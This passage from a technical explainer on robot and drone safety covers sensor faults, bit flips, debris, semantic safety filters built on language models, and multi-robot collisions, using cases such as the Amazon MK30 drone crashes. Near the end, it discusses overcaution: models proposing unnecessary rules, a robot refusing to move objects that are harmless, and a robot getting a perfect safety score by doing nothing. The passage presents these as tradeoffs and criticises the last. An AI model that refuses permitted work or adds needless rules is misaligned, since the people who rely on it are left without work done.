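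A more active check is to reduce the thrust by a fifth for 0.3 seconds before cutting it off. If the drone is on the ground, its accelerometer still reads 1 g because the ground supports the extra load. If it is in the air, the reading drops to 0.8 g, and the software can restore the thrust after the drone has sunk about 9 centimetres. Amazon says it now uses multiple sensor inputs so that one wrong lidar reading cannot cause an accident, but it declined to explain how.

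Extra sensors help only if someone or something uses them. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a crewed helicopter that flew above the height limit of its route because of an altimeter problem. The helicopter's separate radio altimeter was correctly reading 278 feet, but nothing indicates that the pilots consulted it.

### Broken sensors and inadequate sensors

A lidar that works exactly as its maker intended may still be unable to tell a raindrop from the ground. Replacing the lidar would fix a cracked lens, but a new unit of the same model will make this mistake again in the next shower. This is a performance insufficiency, the subject of ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard published in 2022 that complements ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions. Engineers applying ISO 21448 look for triggering conditions, such as rain or low sun, that expose the limits of a working system.

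Inspection can reveal a cracked lens, but it can't reveal that rain will cause a lidar to give false readings, because the lidar isn't damaged. Engineers have to find that limit by testing in the relevant weather or noticing odd readings in service. Amazon found that dust in Phoenix could interfere with a drone's altitude sensor and, in extremely rare cases, make it report the wrong height. The company says this never caused a safety event in service. Amazon paused its whole fleet to make changes, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved a test plan covering them on 12 March 2025, according to FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action*.

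The Oregon crashes are harder to classify. Broken lidars probably didn't cause them, because two aircraft with the same new software shut down within four minutes of each other. If it was raining, the cause was a performance insufficiency that the update had created or made worse. DroneDJ reports that the update made the lidar more sensitive to weak echoes. This helps over dark asphalt, but it can also make the lidar detect raindrops just below the sensor.

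If it wasn't raining, the update may have contained an error that produced a false altitude in any weather. A coding error, rather than a physical failure, would then have caused the crashes. But mist or dust could have had the same effect as rain, and the NTSB's wording fits either explanation. Because the NTSB found that it wasn't raining, a coding error now looks somewhat more likely.

### Dropout, delay, stale data and drift

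Sensors can also mislead software if their readings are mistimed or their accuracy slowly changes. The table shows four such failures in the wheeled robot as it moves towards a wall at 2 m/s, with a new distance reading every 20 milliseconds.

| Failure | What happens | Effect on the robot | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | readings stop arriving | it moves 4 cm for each missed reading | a time limit on the wait |
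| Delay | every reading arrives 150 ms late | the wall seems 30 cm too far away | a time stamp from the sensor |
| Stale data | one old reading repeats for half a second | the wall seems up to 1 m too far away | a time stamp, or the lack of normal noise |
| Drift | the sensor overstates distance by 1 mm more for each hour of use | the wall seems 10 cm too far away after 100 hours | a check against a known distance |

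Time stamps reveal old readings only if the sensor and the computer have synchronised clocks and the sensor records when it took each measurement. If a communication program stamps each message as it forwards it, an old reading will look new. Noise makes distance readings vary slightly even when nothing moves, so fifty identical readings in a row suggest that the sensor has frozen.

A check for sudden changes won't detect drift. If a distance sensor drifts by 1 millimetre an hour, each reading differs from the last by about 6 billionths of a metre, far less than the sensor's noise. A robot can measure the accumulated error at its charging dock, where it knows the true distance to the wall.

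A dropout should be the easiest of the four to handle, because the software can detect that a reading is missing and stop the robot. But programmers can accidentally turn a missing value into a dangerous one. Some sensors report their maximum range when no echo returns, so a glass door may look like an open corridor. Other systems mark a missing number as NaN, short for "not a number". Under the usual rules of computer arithmetic, the test "NaN is less than 0.5" is false, so a robot with the rule "halt if the distance is less than 0.5 metres" will keep moving when the distance is missing. The robot will stop if the rule is instead written as "move only if the distance is at least 0.5 metres".

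### Why plausible errors are harder to catch

Software can easily detect a reading that is missing or physically impossible, like a distance of minus 3 metres. It can detect a wrong but plausible reading only by comparing it with something else, such as another sensor's reading or a prediction.

Whether a reading is plausible also depends on when it arrives. An altitude of zero is implausible for a drone halfway through a delivery, but the first MK30 was already returning to its pad to land, so a reading of zero would soon have been normal.

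A comparison between two sensors must allow for some difference, because healthy sensors never agree exactly, so it can miss errors smaller than that tolerance. ATSB's *Unreliable altitude indications, Boeing 737-476SF, ZK-TLJ, 167 km west of Meekatharra Airport* (2023) describes a freight flight on which the captain's and first officer's displays differed by 340 feet in altitude. The crew also saw a difference in airspeed, but it was within the manufacturer's limits. A monitor that compared only airspeeds would have found no fault in either set of instruments.

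When two sensors disagree, their readings don't show which one is wrong. A third sensor can help if it agrees with one of them, but it may agree with neither. The French accident investigator BEA describes a flight from Limoges to Paris on which the pilots noticed that their two main displays showed different altitudes. They checked the standby altimeter and found that all three altitudes differed significantly. They decided to continue the climb and look for the fault once they were in cruise. The wheeled robot takes only 0.6 seconds to stop from 2 m/s, so if its distance sensors disagree, it should slow down at once or act on the shortest distance until it has more information.

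The shortest distance reading is a cautious choice for a robot that can stop safely. It would be the wrong choice for a drone's landing rule, because the lowest altitude reading would switch off the motors. Engineers therefore have to decide which false value is more dangerous for each rule, not just for each sensor.

### Flipped bits

A correct reading can become false after it reaches the computer. Memory stores each bit, a 0 or a 1, as an electrical state. A high-energy particle passing through the chip can release enough charge to flip a bit, an error engineers call a single-event upset. The chip isn't damaged, and the next value written to that location will be stored correctly. Particles from space cause many more upsets at an airliner's cruising height than at ground level, because the atmosphere absorbs most of them on the way down.

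The effect depends on which bit flips. Suppose the wheeled robot is 0.75 metres from a wall and stores the distance in the common 32-bit format, which has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the scale of the number) and 23 for the fraction (its digits). The table shows the result of flipping each bit in turn.

| Bit that flips | Number of such bits | Stored distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
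| Sign | 1 | −0.75 m | impossible, so a range check catches it |
| Highest exponent bit | 1 | about 2.6 × 10³⁸ m | impossible, so a range check catches it |
| Lowest exponent bit, second or third fraction bit | 3 | 1.5, 0.875 or 0.8125 m | plausible, and the robot may brake late |
| Other exponent bits, first fraction bit | 7 | 0.5 m or less | the robot brakes unnecessarily |
| Other fraction bits | 20 | within about 3 cm of the truth | little or none |

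Only three of the 32 flips produce a plausible and clearly dangerous value, and the next reading replaces it within 20 milliseconds. A flip in a stored setting can do more harm because nothing routinely overwrites it. If one exponent bit changes the robot's assumed braking from 4 to 16 m/s², its filter will require only 0.325 metres to stop from 2 m/s, instead of 0.7 metres. If the robot begins to stop at that shorter distance, it hits the obstacle at 1.7 m/s. The weights of a neural network are also stored numbers, so a flipped bit in one can affect every later decision.

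Error-correcting memory adds check bits to the data. In a small version, devised by the mathematician Richard Hamming, four data bits and three check bits occupy positions 1 to 7. The check bits are in positions 1, 2 and 4, and each makes the number of ones in its group even:

- check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

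If the bit in position 6 flips, checks 2 and 4 fail. Their numbers add up to 6, the position of the error, so the memory flips that bit back. If bits 3 and 5 flip together, the same two checks fail, so the memory flips bit 6 and leaves three wrong bits instead of two. Larger codes add another check bit, which lets them detect double errors but not repair them.

Airliners typically use error-correcting memory, but *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) points out that it does not cover upsets inside the processor. To catch these, two processors can run in lockstep, executing the same instructions while a circuit compares their outputs. A mismatch reveals an error but not which processor made it, so the system has to restart, switch to a backup or enter a safe state. With three processors, a voter can use the output that two of them agree on.

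Software can also protect against corrupted data. Daniels's team, working on the landing gear of the Airbus A380, kept three copies of all critical data and inverted every bit in one of them. If an upset corrupted one copy, the software could restore it from another. None of these methods checks whether the original reading was true, so two lockstep processors given a false altitude of zero will both compute that the drone has landed.

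### The Airbus A320 alert

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet, in smooth air and clear weather, when its nose dropped without a command. *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), a copy of the NTSB's preliminary text, reports that the aircraft lost about 100 feet. Of the 124 people aboard, 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries. The autopilot stayed on, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

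A month later, after analyzing a recent event, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The suspect part was a version of the elevator and aileron computer, which moves the surfaces that control pitch and roll. According to EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026), a malfunction of this computer could, in the worst case, move the elevators strongly enough to exceed the aircraft's structural strength.

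European and US regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, except for short flights without passengers to a place where mechanics could do the work. Kammel and Philip (2025) put the number of affected jets at about 6,000. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers 2,007 US-registered aircraft, of which about 550 might need the change. The FAA estimated that the work would take three hours per aircraft.

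The fix was to return to the previous version of the software. Radiation acts on hardware, but software determines what happens after a bit flips. Comparing the corrupted number with two other copies removes the error, while using the number directly can let the error reach the elevators. Daniels suspects that the new version added a function that the other computers did not cross-check and that lacked enough protection of its own, though he calls this a guess.

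Investigators have not shown that radiation caused the JetBlue event. That explanation comes from Airbus. The NTSB's preliminary text lists a concern with the computer's software design as a possible contributing factor, and EASA lists a malfunction as one. The NTSB investigation was still open when Daniels wrote in May 2026. Because the incident followed the update so soon, he infers that upsets are fairly common and that most aircraft systems tolerate them. One incident is weak evidence for that, though the many established defences he lists suggest that engineers expect upsets.

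### Hot and overloaded computers

Overheating can delay a computer's answers without making them wrong. Most processors slow down to avoid damage when they get too hot. Suppose a robot's camera delivers an image every 30 milliseconds and its computer needs 20 milliseconds to find people in each one. If a blocked fan makes the processor run at half speed, each image takes 40 milliseconds, so the computer can no longer finish one before the next arrives. The delay on any one image seems trivial, since a robot moving at 2 m/s travels only 4 centimetres in the extra 20 milliseconds.

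If the computer handles the images in order, however, it falls another 10 milliseconds behind with every image. After 10 seconds, it is working on an image about 2.5 seconds old, and at 2 m/s the robot is 5 metres further along than the image shows. Every detection is correct for the moment the camera took the image, so checking the results image by image would find no errors. The software can avoid the backlog by discarding every waiting image except the newest. Its results are then at most about 70 milliseconds old, even when the computer runs at half speed.

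A common protection against computer failure is a watchdog timer, a separate counter that resets the computer or triggers a stop unless the program restarts it regularly. The timer detects a crashed program but not an overloaded one that still restarts the counter on time. The robot therefore also needs to limit its speed according to the age of its data. If it can safely travel 10 centimetres before its data is updated, it may move at 2 m/s with data 50 milliseconds old but at only 0.5 m/s with data 200 milliseconds old.

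Engineers can test these protections by deliberately introducing faults, a method called fault injection. Amazon describes using software to stop an MK30's motor, speed controller or propeller in flight, and disabling the main flight computer to see whether the backup can bring the drone home. These tests were part of a programme of 5,166 flights and 908 flight hours. Both kinds of test disable a component, whereas the drones that crashed in Oregon had working parts but a false altitude reading. To test for that fault, engineers would have to feed the software a reading of zero while the drone was high above the ground, preferably in a simulator first. They could also flip stored bits and delay camera images. They could repeat each test at different points in the task, because a false zero is most plausible just before landing.

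## Debris, spills and dropped or dragged objects

A robot with sound motors, accurate sensors and a working computer can still hurt somebody because of a loose object. The table sorts debris by its effect on a household robot, using the relations of the four-variable model: IN for sensing, OUT for the effect of commands and NAT for the surroundings.

| Effect of the debris | Example | Assumption that becomes false |
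|---|---|---|
| It jams a mechanism | a bottle cap lodges in the gripper's hinge | OUT: a command to close the fingers closes them |
| It changes the grip | dish soap coats a glass | NAT: the glass has its usual friction |
| It covers a sensor | flour settles on the camera's window | IN: the image shows whatever is in front of the robot |
| It strikes the robot | a box falls from a shelf onto the arm | NAT: only the motors and gravity move the arm |
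| It strikes a person | a plate slides off the robot's tray onto a foot | possibly none |

A thin film of soap can make a gripper drop a glass. To hold a glass of mass m between two fingers, each finger has to press with a force of at least mg/(2μ), where μ is the coefficient of friction. A 400-gram glass with μ = 0.6 needs about 3.3 newtons from each finger. If soap lowers μ to 0.2, it needs 9.8 newtons. A gripper that always presses with 5 newtons will hold the dry glass and drop the soapy one, although the command and the force are the same.

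When the plate lands on a foot, IN, OUT and NAT may all be true. That is, the sensors may have read correctly, the wheels may have turned as commanded, and the plate may have slid as expected on a tilted tray. The mistake may be in REQ, the description of acceptable results. If REQ covers the robot's position and speed but not the plate's, the software can meet it even when the plate breaks someone's toe.

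### A rover, a space station arm and a delivery drone

On 29 December 2021, pebbles jammed the bit carousel on NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars. After the rover drills a core from a rock, its arm guides the drill bit, with the core inside, into this carousel for storage. NASA's *Assessing Perseverance’s Seventh Sample Collection* (2022) explains that with earlier samples the bit travelled 13.1 centimetres before sensors recorded drag from first contact. This time the drag began about 1 centimetre early and rose much higher than expected. The rover halted the procedure and waited for instructions, as its designers intended.

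The engineers needed about a week to get enough data to understand the problem. They then withdrew the bit, and photographs showed pebble-sized debris in the carousel. The team was confident that the debris had fallen out of the sample tube. A later test ejected the upper two pebbles, according to NASA's *Ejecting Mars' Pebbles* (2022).

The rover's software only had to compare the drag with a precise expected value and stop when the two didn't match, so it did not need to recognise a pebble. Stopping was safe because a parked rover stays where it is, and the only consequence was a delay. A household robot could use the same check when its gripper meets resistance too early, but stopping could be dangerous if the robot is holding a pan of hot oil.

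Debris also hit Canadarm2, the robotic arm on the International Space Station, in 2021. The European Space Agency page *Pierced Canadarm2* (2023) quotes the astronaut Andreas Mogensen, who says the object was 1 millimetre in size and travelling at over 25,000 km/h relative to the station. The Canadian Space Agency found a hole about 5 millimetres across in one of the arm's booms and its thermal blanket. The arm performed as before and carried on with its planned work.

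If the object was a ball of aluminium, it weighed about 1.4 milligrams and had 34 joules of kinetic energy, enough to pierce the boom. Its momentum was only about 0.01 newton-seconds, a 2,500th of the momentum delivered by the knock that pushed the wheeled robot out of its safe set. So the impact could hardly move the arm, and the controller had almost nothing to correct. The arm kept working because the hole missed every critical component, and software had no part in that. If the object had pierced a motor cable, the arm could have stopped working.

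On 20 November 2026, an Amazon MK30 delivery drone dropped off shampoo in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit, Michigan, and began to climb away. According to a preliminary FAA notice cited in *Amazon’s Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation* (Gil, 2026), the drone struck a fibre-optic cable and a garage before becoming entangled in power lines. Jim Brennan, whose wife had ordered the shampoo, told a local television station that the cable knocked off a propeller and that the drone tried to keep climbing before it crashed. Nobody was hurt. The FAA is investigating, and for now Brennan's account is the only source for the lost propeller.

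If he is right, two assumptions failed in one collision: that the air above the garden was clear (NAT), because of the cable, and that the drone would climb as commanded (OUT), because of the missing propeller. The propeller and the drone then became falling objects. An MK30 weighs about 38 kilograms, so a fall from 5 metres releases roughly 1,850 joules, more than three times as much as the toppling humanoid.

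Amazon calls such incidents extremely rare and says its drones make nearly 6,000 flights a day. Gil lists earlier collisions with a crane's boom in Arizona and with an internet cable and an apartment building in Texas. A map made before the flight can easily omit a cable or a crane.

### Pulling over a pitcher without touching it

Many software constraints measure distance from the robot's own body, but an object in the gripper extends the robot's reach. Suppose a rule keeps the gripper 10 centimetres from people, and the gripper holds a knife whose blade sticks out 15 centimetres. The tip can enter a person's body while the gripper is still the required distance away. A plate that leaves the gripper horizontally at 1 m/s, 1.2 metres above the floor, lands about half a metre further on, which may be outside the area where the arm moves.

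Software can account for a knife in the robot's grip by treating it as part of the arm, but objects that the robot moves without holding are harder to account for. Tsai and colleagues imagine someone asking Tony to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of a table. The arm can follow a path that touches nothing forbidden and still drag the pitcher off the table.

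Some invented numbers show how badly a distance rule suits this scene. The rule keeps the arm at least 0.1 metres from the pitcher, so

h = dist(arm, pitcher) − 0.1

The pitcher's centre is 0.1 metres from the table's edge. The robot is holding the lamp just past that edge, 0.3 metres from the pitcher, with 0.6 metres of cord between the lamp and the handle. The robot then carries the lamp straight away from the table at 0.25 m/s.

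At the start, h is 0.2. After 1.2 seconds, the cord is taut, the arm is 0.6 metres from the pitcher and h has risen to 0.5. The pitcher then slides along behind the lamp, so h stays at 0.5. After another 0.4 seconds, the pitcher's centre passes the edge and it tips off the table. Because h never fell, a filter that enforced this rule would not have intervened.

If the software knew about the cord, it could add the rule h = 0.6 − dist(arm, pitcher), which keeps the arm close enough to the pitcher for the cord to stay slack. A barrier filter can enforce this maximum distance as easily as a minimum distance. But the software can't tell from the positions of the lamp and pitcher that the robot needs both limits.

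A force sensor in the wrist gives the robot another chance to stop in time. If the pitcher weighs 2 kilograms and its coefficient of friction with the table is 0.3, dragging it takes about 6 newtons. If the arm stops within 0.1 seconds of that extra pull, the pitcher slides less than 3 of its 10 centimetres. But dragging an empty pitcher might take only 2 newtons, which the software could mistake for ordinary drag from the cord. An abrupt stop can leave the cord under tension, as Tsai and colleagues point out, so the robot may also have to move back.

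They distinguish two mistakes that can break the pitcher. If Tony misses the cord, the failure is in grounding, which means connecting a requirement to the objects and relations in the scene. If Tony's software represents the cord but the arm still pulls the pitcher, the failure comes later, in predicting the effect, forming the constraint or enforcing it. They propose testing the robot twice with the same request and object positions, changing only the route of the cord. A robot that behaves identically both times has not taken the cord into account.

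Tabbara and colleagues use a definition of failure that covers the pitcher. They count a violation whenever a protected object moves, tilts, topples or spills, whether the cause is the robot, something it holds or another object it has moved. They note that such failures do not naturally reduce to a fixed distance, so turning the definition into a rule requires another method.

### Rules that depend on what the robot is holding

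Researchers have begun to use AI models to infer these rules from images and language. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a semantic safety filter, which enforces rules based on what objects are as well as where they are. For example, a robot arm may carry a dry sponge over a laptop but not a cup of water.

The system combines 50 to 200 images into a three-dimensional map of labelled objects. It then queries a language model, GPT-4o, about each combination of the held object, another object and a spatial relationship, such as "above". It repeats each query and takes the majority answer. If the model labels water above a laptop unsafe, the software extends the laptop's shape upward past the arm's reach and constrains the gripper to stay out of that space. The model's answers also determine whether the arm should approach an object cautiously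 and whether it must avoid tilting its load. In one demonstration, the cautious setting changed α(h) from h² to h²/4, which cut the permitted speed of approach to a quarter.

The researchers tested the arm with no filter, with a filter that considered only geometry, and with a semantic filter, using 40 remotely controlled movements for each. With a cup of water near a laptop and books, the arm was breaking a constraint 59% of the time with no filter, 42% with the geometric filter, and never with the semantic filter. The geometric filter was enough for the dry sponge, which needed no extra rules.

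The researchers counted only violations of constraints that the system had generated, so the language model could have missed some constraints despite the filter's perfect score. In a separate test on more than 50 constraints, the model found 99% of the correct ones, but 40% of those it proposed were unnecessary. The researchers had also adjusted their questions to the model until it did well on their validation data, so it may do worse elsewhere, though newer models may do better.

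Unnecessary rules don't necessarily slow the work down. In a small comparison, people moving bottles by remote control completed 132 transfers an hour with the filter and 120 without it, while violations fell from 5% of the time to none. However, the scenes were static apart from the object in the gripper, and the rules about spatial relationships restricted where the gripper could go. A rule such as "not above the laptop" concerns where objects are, so it doesn't capture how a caught cord can make objects move together.

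### Learning from imagined accidents

A language model needs to know about many kinds of accidents to propose good rules. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduces ASIMOV, a collection of test questions from Google DeepMind about everyday hazards. Semantic safety is the paper's term for the many common-sense constraints that nobody could list in full, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove.

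Some questions start from ordinary images of homes and offices. A model suggests a dangerous change, such as adding a small child beside the robot, and an image generator edits the image to match, so nobody has to be put at risk to create the scene. The model then writes a context and several instructions for the new scene, some of them harmful. Other questions are based on hospital injury reports. In one of these questions, a school custodian has just mopped a hallway and can either put up warning signs or leave without them.

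The researchers also generated "constitutions", lists of written rules that a model receives before it judges an instruction. Automatically amending one constitution raised agreement with the desired answers from 68.7% to 80.6%. With the best constitution, agreement was 84.3%, so about one answer in six was still wrong. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are much stronger.

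A higher score would solve only part of the problem, because these questions cover only whether an instruction is undesirable in a given scene. "Move the lamp" is a reasonable instruction even when the cord has caught on the pitcher. The harm depends on the path the arm takes, so a robot also has to judge each movement.

### CORE's trials on a robot dog

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, which infers safety rules while a robot is moving. Its vision-language model, which takes both images and text, describes safe and unsafe regions with four terms: on, near, around and between. For instance, CORE treats the area around a wet-floor sign and the space between cones in a line as unsafe. A wet-floor sign can thus warn a robot about poor grip before hard braking reveals it.

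Other software finds the named objects in the image and uses depth measurements to place safe and unsafe points on a map of 20-centimetre squares. A square counts as safe if at least half of its points are safe. A barrier filter uses the distance to the nearest boundary between safe and unsafe areas as h.

Counting points in this way reduces the effect of a single bad image, but it can delay the response to a new spill. If each image adds 20 points to a square, ten images of dry floor leave 200 safe points, and the square counts as safe until more than ten images have shown the spill.

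In simulation, CORE completed 57 of 60 runs correctly. Half of the runs directed the robot into a hazard, such as an area behind traffic cones, and CORE prevented 28 of those 30 violations. A version that had to write its rules before seeing the scene prevented 5, and a filter that avoided only physical obstacles prevented none. In the two violations that CORE missed, its model produced the correct rule too late. The model took an average of 4.1 seconds per image, during which a robot moving at 0.5 m/s covers about 2 metres.

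Tsai and colleagues cite 30 trials with Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, in a laboratory with people, desks and hazard signs. CORE succeeded in 26 trials, 13 of the 15 safe tasks and 13 of the 15 unsafe ones. One failure came from an overcautious rule that blocked a safe route, and the other three came from misidentified objects and misplaced boundaries.

The trials are weak evidence of how often CORE would fail elsewhere. If the 15 unsafe runs were independent, two failures would be compatible with a true failure rate from about 2% to 40%. The runs were five repetitions of each of three tasks, so they may not have been independent, and the uncertainty could be greater.

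None of the failures came from enforcement, but enforcement was relatively easy in these trials. CORE's motion model assumes that the robot reaches any commanded velocity instantly, so zero velocity is always a permitted command. Kim warns that passively safe systems like this can make a filter look better than it is. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that high-speed driving would need a more accurate model.

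CORE's mathematical guarantee covers errors in perception. For a robot that starts with 4 metres of safe space around it, the researchers calculate that at least 90% of journeys will stay out of unsafe regions. This figure depends on how reliably the model detects hazards, which they estimated from its performance on 100 images from their own experiments. The guarantee therefore assumes that the model will detect hazards in new places at least as reliably as estimated.

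### A fitting rule and a remaining way to obey it

Tsai and colleagues distinguish two properties. Protection validity means that the robot's active constraints still express the safety requirement, given the present scene and what happened earlier. Protection viability means that the robot still has a safe way to satisfy those constraints.

The distance rule in the lamp example is invalid from the start because it does not protect a pitcher on a cord. Until shortly before the pitcher tips, the robot can still stop and move back safely. In Michigan, the rule "do not hit buildings" was still valid after the cable strike, but a drone with a missing propeller may have had no way to obey it. When CORE's rules came late in simulation, the model corrected the constraint only after the robot could no longer avoid violating it.

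Validity can also depend on events that leave no visible trace. Tsai and colleagues imagine that Tony wipes up spilled paint with a dark cloth, but another task interrupts the rinsing. When someone later asks Tony to wipe a light-coloured chair, the folded cloth looks clean, and the task log may list it as cleaned. Tsai and colleagues propose that the robot keep the restriction on that cloth until it has checked the same cloth or received a valid confirmation.

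The same problem arises with the lamp if Tony notices the cord, leaves to do something else and comes back. An approval given before the interruption may no longer fit the scene, and Tony may no longer remember the cord. Robots that summarise their memories to save space could easily discard such a detail once the current task no longer requires it.

### Treating unknown relations as unsafe

A robot may not be able to represent every relation between the objects in a home, because the number of relations grows quickly with the number of objects. Brunke and colleagues tested their filter in a scene with 17 objects, which form 136 pairs. Their system considers 12 spatial relationships, so there are at least 1,632 possible facts about those pairs. Cords, hidden liquids and groups of three objects would add more.

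The robot doesn't need all of these facts at once. If it is about to move one object, it can limit its questions to relations that involve that object. In the same scene, with 16 other objects and 12 relationships, that leaves 192 questions. Tsai and colleagues suggest narrowing the search further, to facts that could change which action is safe, and treating an unresolved relation as unknown rather than safe. If Tony cannot see whether the cord passes through the handle, it should look from another angle or ask the user. If the answer is still unclear, it should choose a movement that is safe in either case, or leave the lamp alone.

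This caution can make a robot much less useful, depending mostly on how easily the robot can resolve its doubts. Suppose, for illustration, that a household robot moves 200 objects a day and cannot rule out a hidden connection for 40 of them, but only one is actually connected to something. Refusing to move all 40 would prevent one accident and leave 39 harmless tasks undone. If a second look takes 10 seconds and always settles the question, the robot can prevent the accident and finish the other 39 tasks with less than 7 minutes of extra checking a day. If it has to ask a person each time, it interrupts someone 40 times a day, and that person may soon start approving requests without looking.

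Refusing to act can also be dangerous. A lamp with a hot bulb against a curtain may start a fire if the robot leaves it there. Tsai and colleagues want tests to distinguish a safe but unfinished task from both an unsafe failure and an unnecessary refusal, because otherwise a robot could get a perfect safety score by doing nothing.

The sceptic's objection remains strong for kinds of connection that the software never checks for, because it cannot be cautious about them as it can about a cord it sees poorly. A broader default would help, such as assuming that anything touching the lamp may move with it. The robot could also lift the lamp slowly and watch whether other objects move. But with 30 centimetres of slack in the cord, the pitcher would not move at first. The robot would have to keep a camera on the table behind it while carrying the lamp away, and react in the 0.4 seconds between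 the pitcher starting to move and falling.

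## Accidental contact between machines

When Tony carried the lamp away, the cord pulled over a pitcher that the arm never touched. Something else can also move a robot, which may then hurt a person even while its own software is holding it still.

Suppose a 100-kilogram robot is parked with its wheels locked and its software commanding zero speed. A person is standing 0.10 metres behind it. An identical robot with failed brakes rolls into its front at 2 m/s, and the two stick together. Their total momentum stays the same, so

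100 × 2 = (100 + 100) × v

and they move off at v = 1 m/s. If both skid with a friction coefficient of 0.3, they slow down at about 2.9 m/s² and would slide 0.17 metres on an empty floor. After 0.10 metres they are still moving at about 0.6 m/s, and the parked robot hits the person.

This is a fairly mild version of the accident. If the runaway robot's wheels keep turning freely, only the parked robot's locked wheels resist the motion, and the impact speed rises to about 0.8 m/s. If the robots collide without losing any energy, the runaway stops and the parked robot hits the person at about 1.8 m/s.

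In Jackson's terms, the parked robot's specification was true throughout, because its software sent no command to move. The requirement "no one is struck" became false because the designers' assumption about the surroundings (NAT), that nothing would push the robot, was false. Standing still is passively safe only under that assumption, and brakes cannot cancel a blow while it lasts. If the runaway robot's software commanded full braking, its specification was also true, and the false assumption was that a braking command slows the robot (OUT). Neither robot's command log would contain a violation, and an investigator who examined only the robot that hit the person would find nothing wrong with it.

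Better software in the parked robot would not have helped much. Moving aside would have been worse for the person, because it would have left them in the path of a robot with 200 joules of kinetic energy, whereas the joined robots have about 41 joules left when they reach the person.

### Constraints that two robots share

A rule against collisions between robots depends on what both of them do. *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (2026) classifies constraints by whether they involve one robot, two, or three or more. A rule about staying out of a room involves one robot, and a rule about keeping apart involves at least two. For a pair, the barrier condition becomes

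ḣ = (effect of current motion) + (effect of command 1) + (effect of command 2) ≥ −α(h)

Only the sum has to satisfy the condition, so designers must decide how much each robot contributes.

Suppose two of the wheeled robots from the braking example approach each other head-on at 2 m/s. Each needs 0.7 metres to stop, so a gap of 1.4 metres is enough if both brake. If one robot's brakes fail at that distance, the other still brakes as its rule requires, and they collide 0.4 seconds later at a closing speed of 2.8 m/s. A larger gap would let the working robot stop first, but on a level floor the other would keep rolling towards it. The working robot would have to back away or turn, but its rule covers only braking.

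The paper's mathematics can represent a brake failure by shrinking the limited set of commands available to the affected robot. The other robot can then do more to avoid contact, provided that its software registers the failure in time and its motors can deliver the extra motion.

Robots that stop correctly can also block each other. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026) defines deadlock as a state in which every robot's speed and filtered command are zero and none has cleared the unsafe region, such as a narrow crossing. Every safety rule holds, but no robot can finish its task. The paper's controller is designed to make deadlock impossible by including a penalty that encourages one robot in each pair to yield. This works for robots that move as modelled. If the robot with priority has a dead motor, the one that yields may wait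 until somebody intervenes.

### Fire and falling stock

Contact can also release energy unrelated to the robots' speed. On 16 July 2021, three robots collided on the storage grid of a warehouse in Erith, London, where the online supermarket Ocado uses robots to collect groceries, and a fire followed. The Grocer reports that about 800 staff had left the building by the time fire crews arrived, and that about 100 firefighters and 15 fire engines attended. Crews were still damping down hot spots early the next morning. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) says that nobody was injured and that the damage was limited to less than 1% of the grid.

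Ocado said the collision caused the fire but did not explain why the robots collided or how the impact started it. A damaged battery is an obvious possible cause, but no published technical account confirms it. Without such an account, it is unclear how much a failed part, a software error or a mistake in running the site contributed.

An earlier Ocado fire, at Andover in 2019, started without a collision. Bateman, in *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders*, writes that a fault in a battery charging unit set fire to a robot's plastic lid, while The Grocer attributes the fire to an electrical fault in a battery.

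A rule about positions could have forbidden the collision at Erith, and the fire would presumably not have started if the robots had kept to it. But such a rule does not account for fire itself, because two robots parked side by side have the same h whether their batteries are cold or one is burning. Engineers could add a temperature rule, such as h = T_max − T, where T is the battery's temperature. The software can enforce that rule only if it has a command that makes h rise, and a robot's motors cannot cool a battery that has begun to burn. The software could disconnect the battery early or send other robots away, both of which might limit the damage.

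A cap on collision energy would not limit the energy of a fire either. The runaway robot in the opening example had 200 joules of kinetic energy, while a 1-kilowatt-hour battery stores 3.6 million joules. Ocado credits its sprinklers and other fire protection with containing the Erith fire, and these work whether or not anyone foresaw the collision.

Objects stored at height also hold energy that a collision can release. Safety+Health's *OSHA's most interesting cases* describes an accident on 12 December 2020 involving a turret truck, a forklift for narrow aisles. Drivers steer these trucks to the aisles, where an automatic system takes over. During this switch, a truck moving at only 5 mph (2.2 m/s) hit an upright of a storage rack. The 231-foot rack collapsed, dropping much of its 1.5 million pounds (680 tonnes) of stock, and killed a worker 200 feet (61 metres) from the impact. A minimum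 separation between the truck and people could hardly have protected that worker. The published description does not specify whether the driver or the automatic system caused the impact, but OSHA cited the employer for a serious violation.

### Wrong information about where things are

Working machines can collide because their operators have given them information about their surroundings that is out of date or puts objects in the wrong place. On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. Adam Report's *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA, accident* (2025) reproduces the NTSB's account. The crane arrived at 5:30 a.m., and at about 6:58 Amazon's ground crews scanned the area from rooftops and saw no obstructions. The crane went up between 7:30 and 8:00. Its tip reached about 197 feet, and the drones' planned route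 was about 200 feet above the ground.

The first drone struck the crane at 9:49. The operator stopped work and was assessing the strike when the second one hit. Nobody was injured, but the battery came out of each drone and caught fire.

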